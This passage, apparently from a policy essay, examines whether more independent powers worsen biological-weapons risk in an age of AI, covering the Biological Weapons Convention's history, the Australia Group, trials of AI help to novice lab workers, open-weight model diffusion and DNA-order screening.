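*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the original paper concedes that history doesn't support its principle of conformity. Conformity would have stopped many useful inventions and acts of dissent as well as harmful ones. That is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is a weaker reason to exempt engineered diseases, because one more experiment usually brings a modest benefit, while the possible harm is far greater than anything in the historical record.

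### Whether defence can catch up

Some technologies favour attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show how this could happen when both sides spend more. Suppose a piece of software has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find *x* of them at random. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

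$$x\left(1-\frac{x}{10}\right)$$

If each side finds one of the ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws it can use. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

For this to work, the defender must be able to cover every weak point and be safe at each one. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because each interceptor can miss and only so many can fly at once without interfering with one another. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through.

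Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. A vaccine protects against one disease, much as a patch fixes one flaw. An attacker could choose a different disease, so developing vaccines one by one might never cover every disease an attacker could use. Cleaner indoor air, good masks and early detection work against many diseases at once. If enough countries paid for them, defence might eventually gain the advantage, but nobody has shown that it would.

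Attackers probably have the advantage in biosecurity for now, and AI may increase it, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that having better AI than the attacker may not be enough, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. If so, even a long American lead in AI would not by itself protect people from an attacker using an older model.

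Defences also help only if defenders spend money on them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about cybersecurity, where leading technology companies invest heavily in protection and many other organisations don't. In biology, a rich and well-organised Japan or Germany can afford defences that it could not if it were poor and dependent.

### What the bioweapons record shows

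The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its history is the best test of whether the number of powers affects how hard these weapons are to control, although that history is short and may omit secret programmes.

The Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, committed the worst violation of the convention. After signing, it expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people, some of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

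South Africa is the clearest case of a middle power breaking the convention. It joined in 1975, but in 1981 its apartheid government began Project Coast, which developed chemical and biological agents, partly to kill the government's opponents. The government was isolated abroad and feared its own population, most of whom could not vote. The programme ended with apartheid in the 1990s.

Britain tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island during the Second World War but gave up offensive work in the 1950s. In 1968 it proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, which became the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969.

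Governments later tried to add inspections. They worked for more than six years on a protocol that would require states to declare certain sites and accept visits to them, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would expose biodefence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. They had a point about cheats, since the equipment in a vaccine factory can also serve a weapons programme. Many American allies thought imperfect inspections were better than none, but the talks worked by consensus, so they couldn't adopt the protocol without American agreement.

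One of the two superpowers cheated on a huge scale, and when only one superpower remained, it blocked the attempt to check for cheating. Today the convention has almost 190 members, and the US government accuses only Russia and North Korea of having active offensive programmes. The conduct of governments explains this record better than the number of independent states does. If that number were the main cause, there should be many more such programmes. Since the convention, the known large programmes have belonged to governments that their people could not freely vote out.

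But democracy only partly explains this, because Britain, Canada, France and the United States all had biological weapons programmes before giving them up. They could do without these weapons because they had nuclear weapons or American protection. South Africa had no such protector and felt surrounded. This suggests that a secure middle power has less reason to want biological weapons, while one that expects someone else's superintelligence to dominate it might want a cheap way to threaten its enemies.

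Power makes it easier to refuse inspections. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had to let in UN inspectors, who eventually uncovered its biological programme and destroyed its main factory. Russia let American and British experts visit some civilian sites in the early 1990s, but it never opened its military ones, and nobody could force a nuclear power to do so. A stronger Germany or South Korea could also refuse, although neither has shown any wish to.

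Good government does not prevent every failure either. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and became the last person known to have died of it. In Japan, the police did not stop the Aum Shinrikyo cult from trying to make biological weapons. Those attempts failed, but the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

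### The Australia Group

Australia, a middle power, set up one of the most useful controls on these weapons. Iraq made chemical weapons in the 1980s partly with materials bought from Western companies. National export rules differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to make their rules match, and in the early 1990s they extended the rules to biological materials and equipment.

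The Australia Group now has 42 member countries and the EU. They keep common lists of items that need an export licence, and tell one another when they refuse a sale. A member is supposed to consult the country that refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. The arrangement is not based on a treaty, and each government makes its own decisions.

This partly solves the problem of many independent suppliers without reducing their number. Australia, Germany and Japan didn't need a single authority, because sharing information was enough to stop a buyer from playing them off against one another. But China and Russia are not members, and a determined government can make much of the equipment itself. Export controls also work much better on physical goods, such as fermenters, than on knowledge or software, which can be sent over the internet.

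### What AI has added so far

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The experiment randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual filters against dangerous requests, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

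Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome measured. The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI models often gave wrong details on the hardest design work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

AI may still have helped. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on them. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

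AI seems to help much more with work on a computer than with hands-on laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. So hands-on skill may now be the main obstacle for a beginner. That obstacle would shrink if robots did the laboratory work, or if companies ran experiments for customers without asking what they were for.

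Developers are also testing their own models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Beginners used one of the models to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial can't establish this because it had few participants, one extreme result and no statistically significant finding. Comparing two models also provides little evidence of how much either one helps.

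Anthropic and OpenAI have been more cautious, adding safeguards to their strongest models since mid-2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. No public trial has yet tested how well beginners do in a laboratory with 2026 models, so the Cambridge result is best read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

### Models that anyone can download

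Safeguards on a closed model protect people only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader measure of ability, it put the average gap at about three months. Even with a one-year gap, models as good as those in the Cambridge trial would have been free to download by the summer of 2026.

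These estimates are for general ability, and the gap in biology may be different. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, which is harder to reverse than a filter added afterwards. Still, if a closed model became dangerously good at biology, governments might have only three to twelve months to prepare before other developers released an equally capable open-weight model.

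Once a dangerous open-weight model is on the internet, the number of powers hardly matters. A criminal in Belgium can download a Chinese model whether Belgium is strong or weak. Before release, the risk depends on how many developers could release the model and how many governments could stop them. At present, those are mainly the American and Chinese governments. If France, Japan and Canada each paid for a near-frontier open-weight model to become less dependent on the United States, three more governments would have to judge correctly whether a release was safe. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and a good reason for middle powers to agree on common tests before any of them releases such a model.

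### Controls and defences

Bostrom's most drastic remedy is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't recommend building it, but warns that it would take many years to set up, while the danger might become clear only days before an attack. The system would have to cover every country where an attacker could work. It would also be an ideal tool for a dictator, so the fewer powers there were, the more everyone would depend on those powers staying free.

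Checking orders for synthetic DNA is much less intrusive. Companies that make DNA for researchers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA for laboratories, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. This would not require limiting the number of powers, since each government could supervise the companies on its own territory.

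The rules are still patchy. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, screen their orders voluntarily and say they have about 80% of the market. British guidance from 2024 is also voluntary. That year the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision of the policy in May 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. One careless supplier can undo much of this work, so an EU law would help most if it also covered foreign companies that sell to Europeans.

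With vaccines and treatments, by contrast, one success can help everybody. If each country had an independent 30% chance of developing a good vaccine in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 51% with two countries and 97% with ten. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the German company BioNTech developed one of the most widely used vaccines with Pfizer, and Oxford University developed another with AstraZeneca. A British trial found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives among very ill patients. Some of these successes would have happened in a world with two powers, but probably not all.

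Detection also improves when more countries can do it well, provided they are willing to report what they find. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021 and told the world within days. Many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A country that could count on vaccines and financial help after reporting an outbreak would have less reason to hide it.

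Middle powers might put more effort into such defences than the leading AI states. Leicht argues that if American officials become worried about misuse, they may try to regulate the models, whereas European officials can't do that and would have to pay for protection. He also expects criminals and terrorists to target rich middle powers early, because their governments are less prepared. Europe's rearmament gives European governments a budget and a reason to act. Everyone would benefit if some of that money went into vaccines and detection, since these don't threaten anybody.

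Suppliers of frontier AI could also guarantee access to their best models only to countries that require DNA screening, license high-risk laboratories and report outbreaks promptly. The Netherlands and Japan could demand the same of the United States in return for chipmaking equipment. Neither deal would need a world government, and each side would have something to withhold if the other stopped complying.
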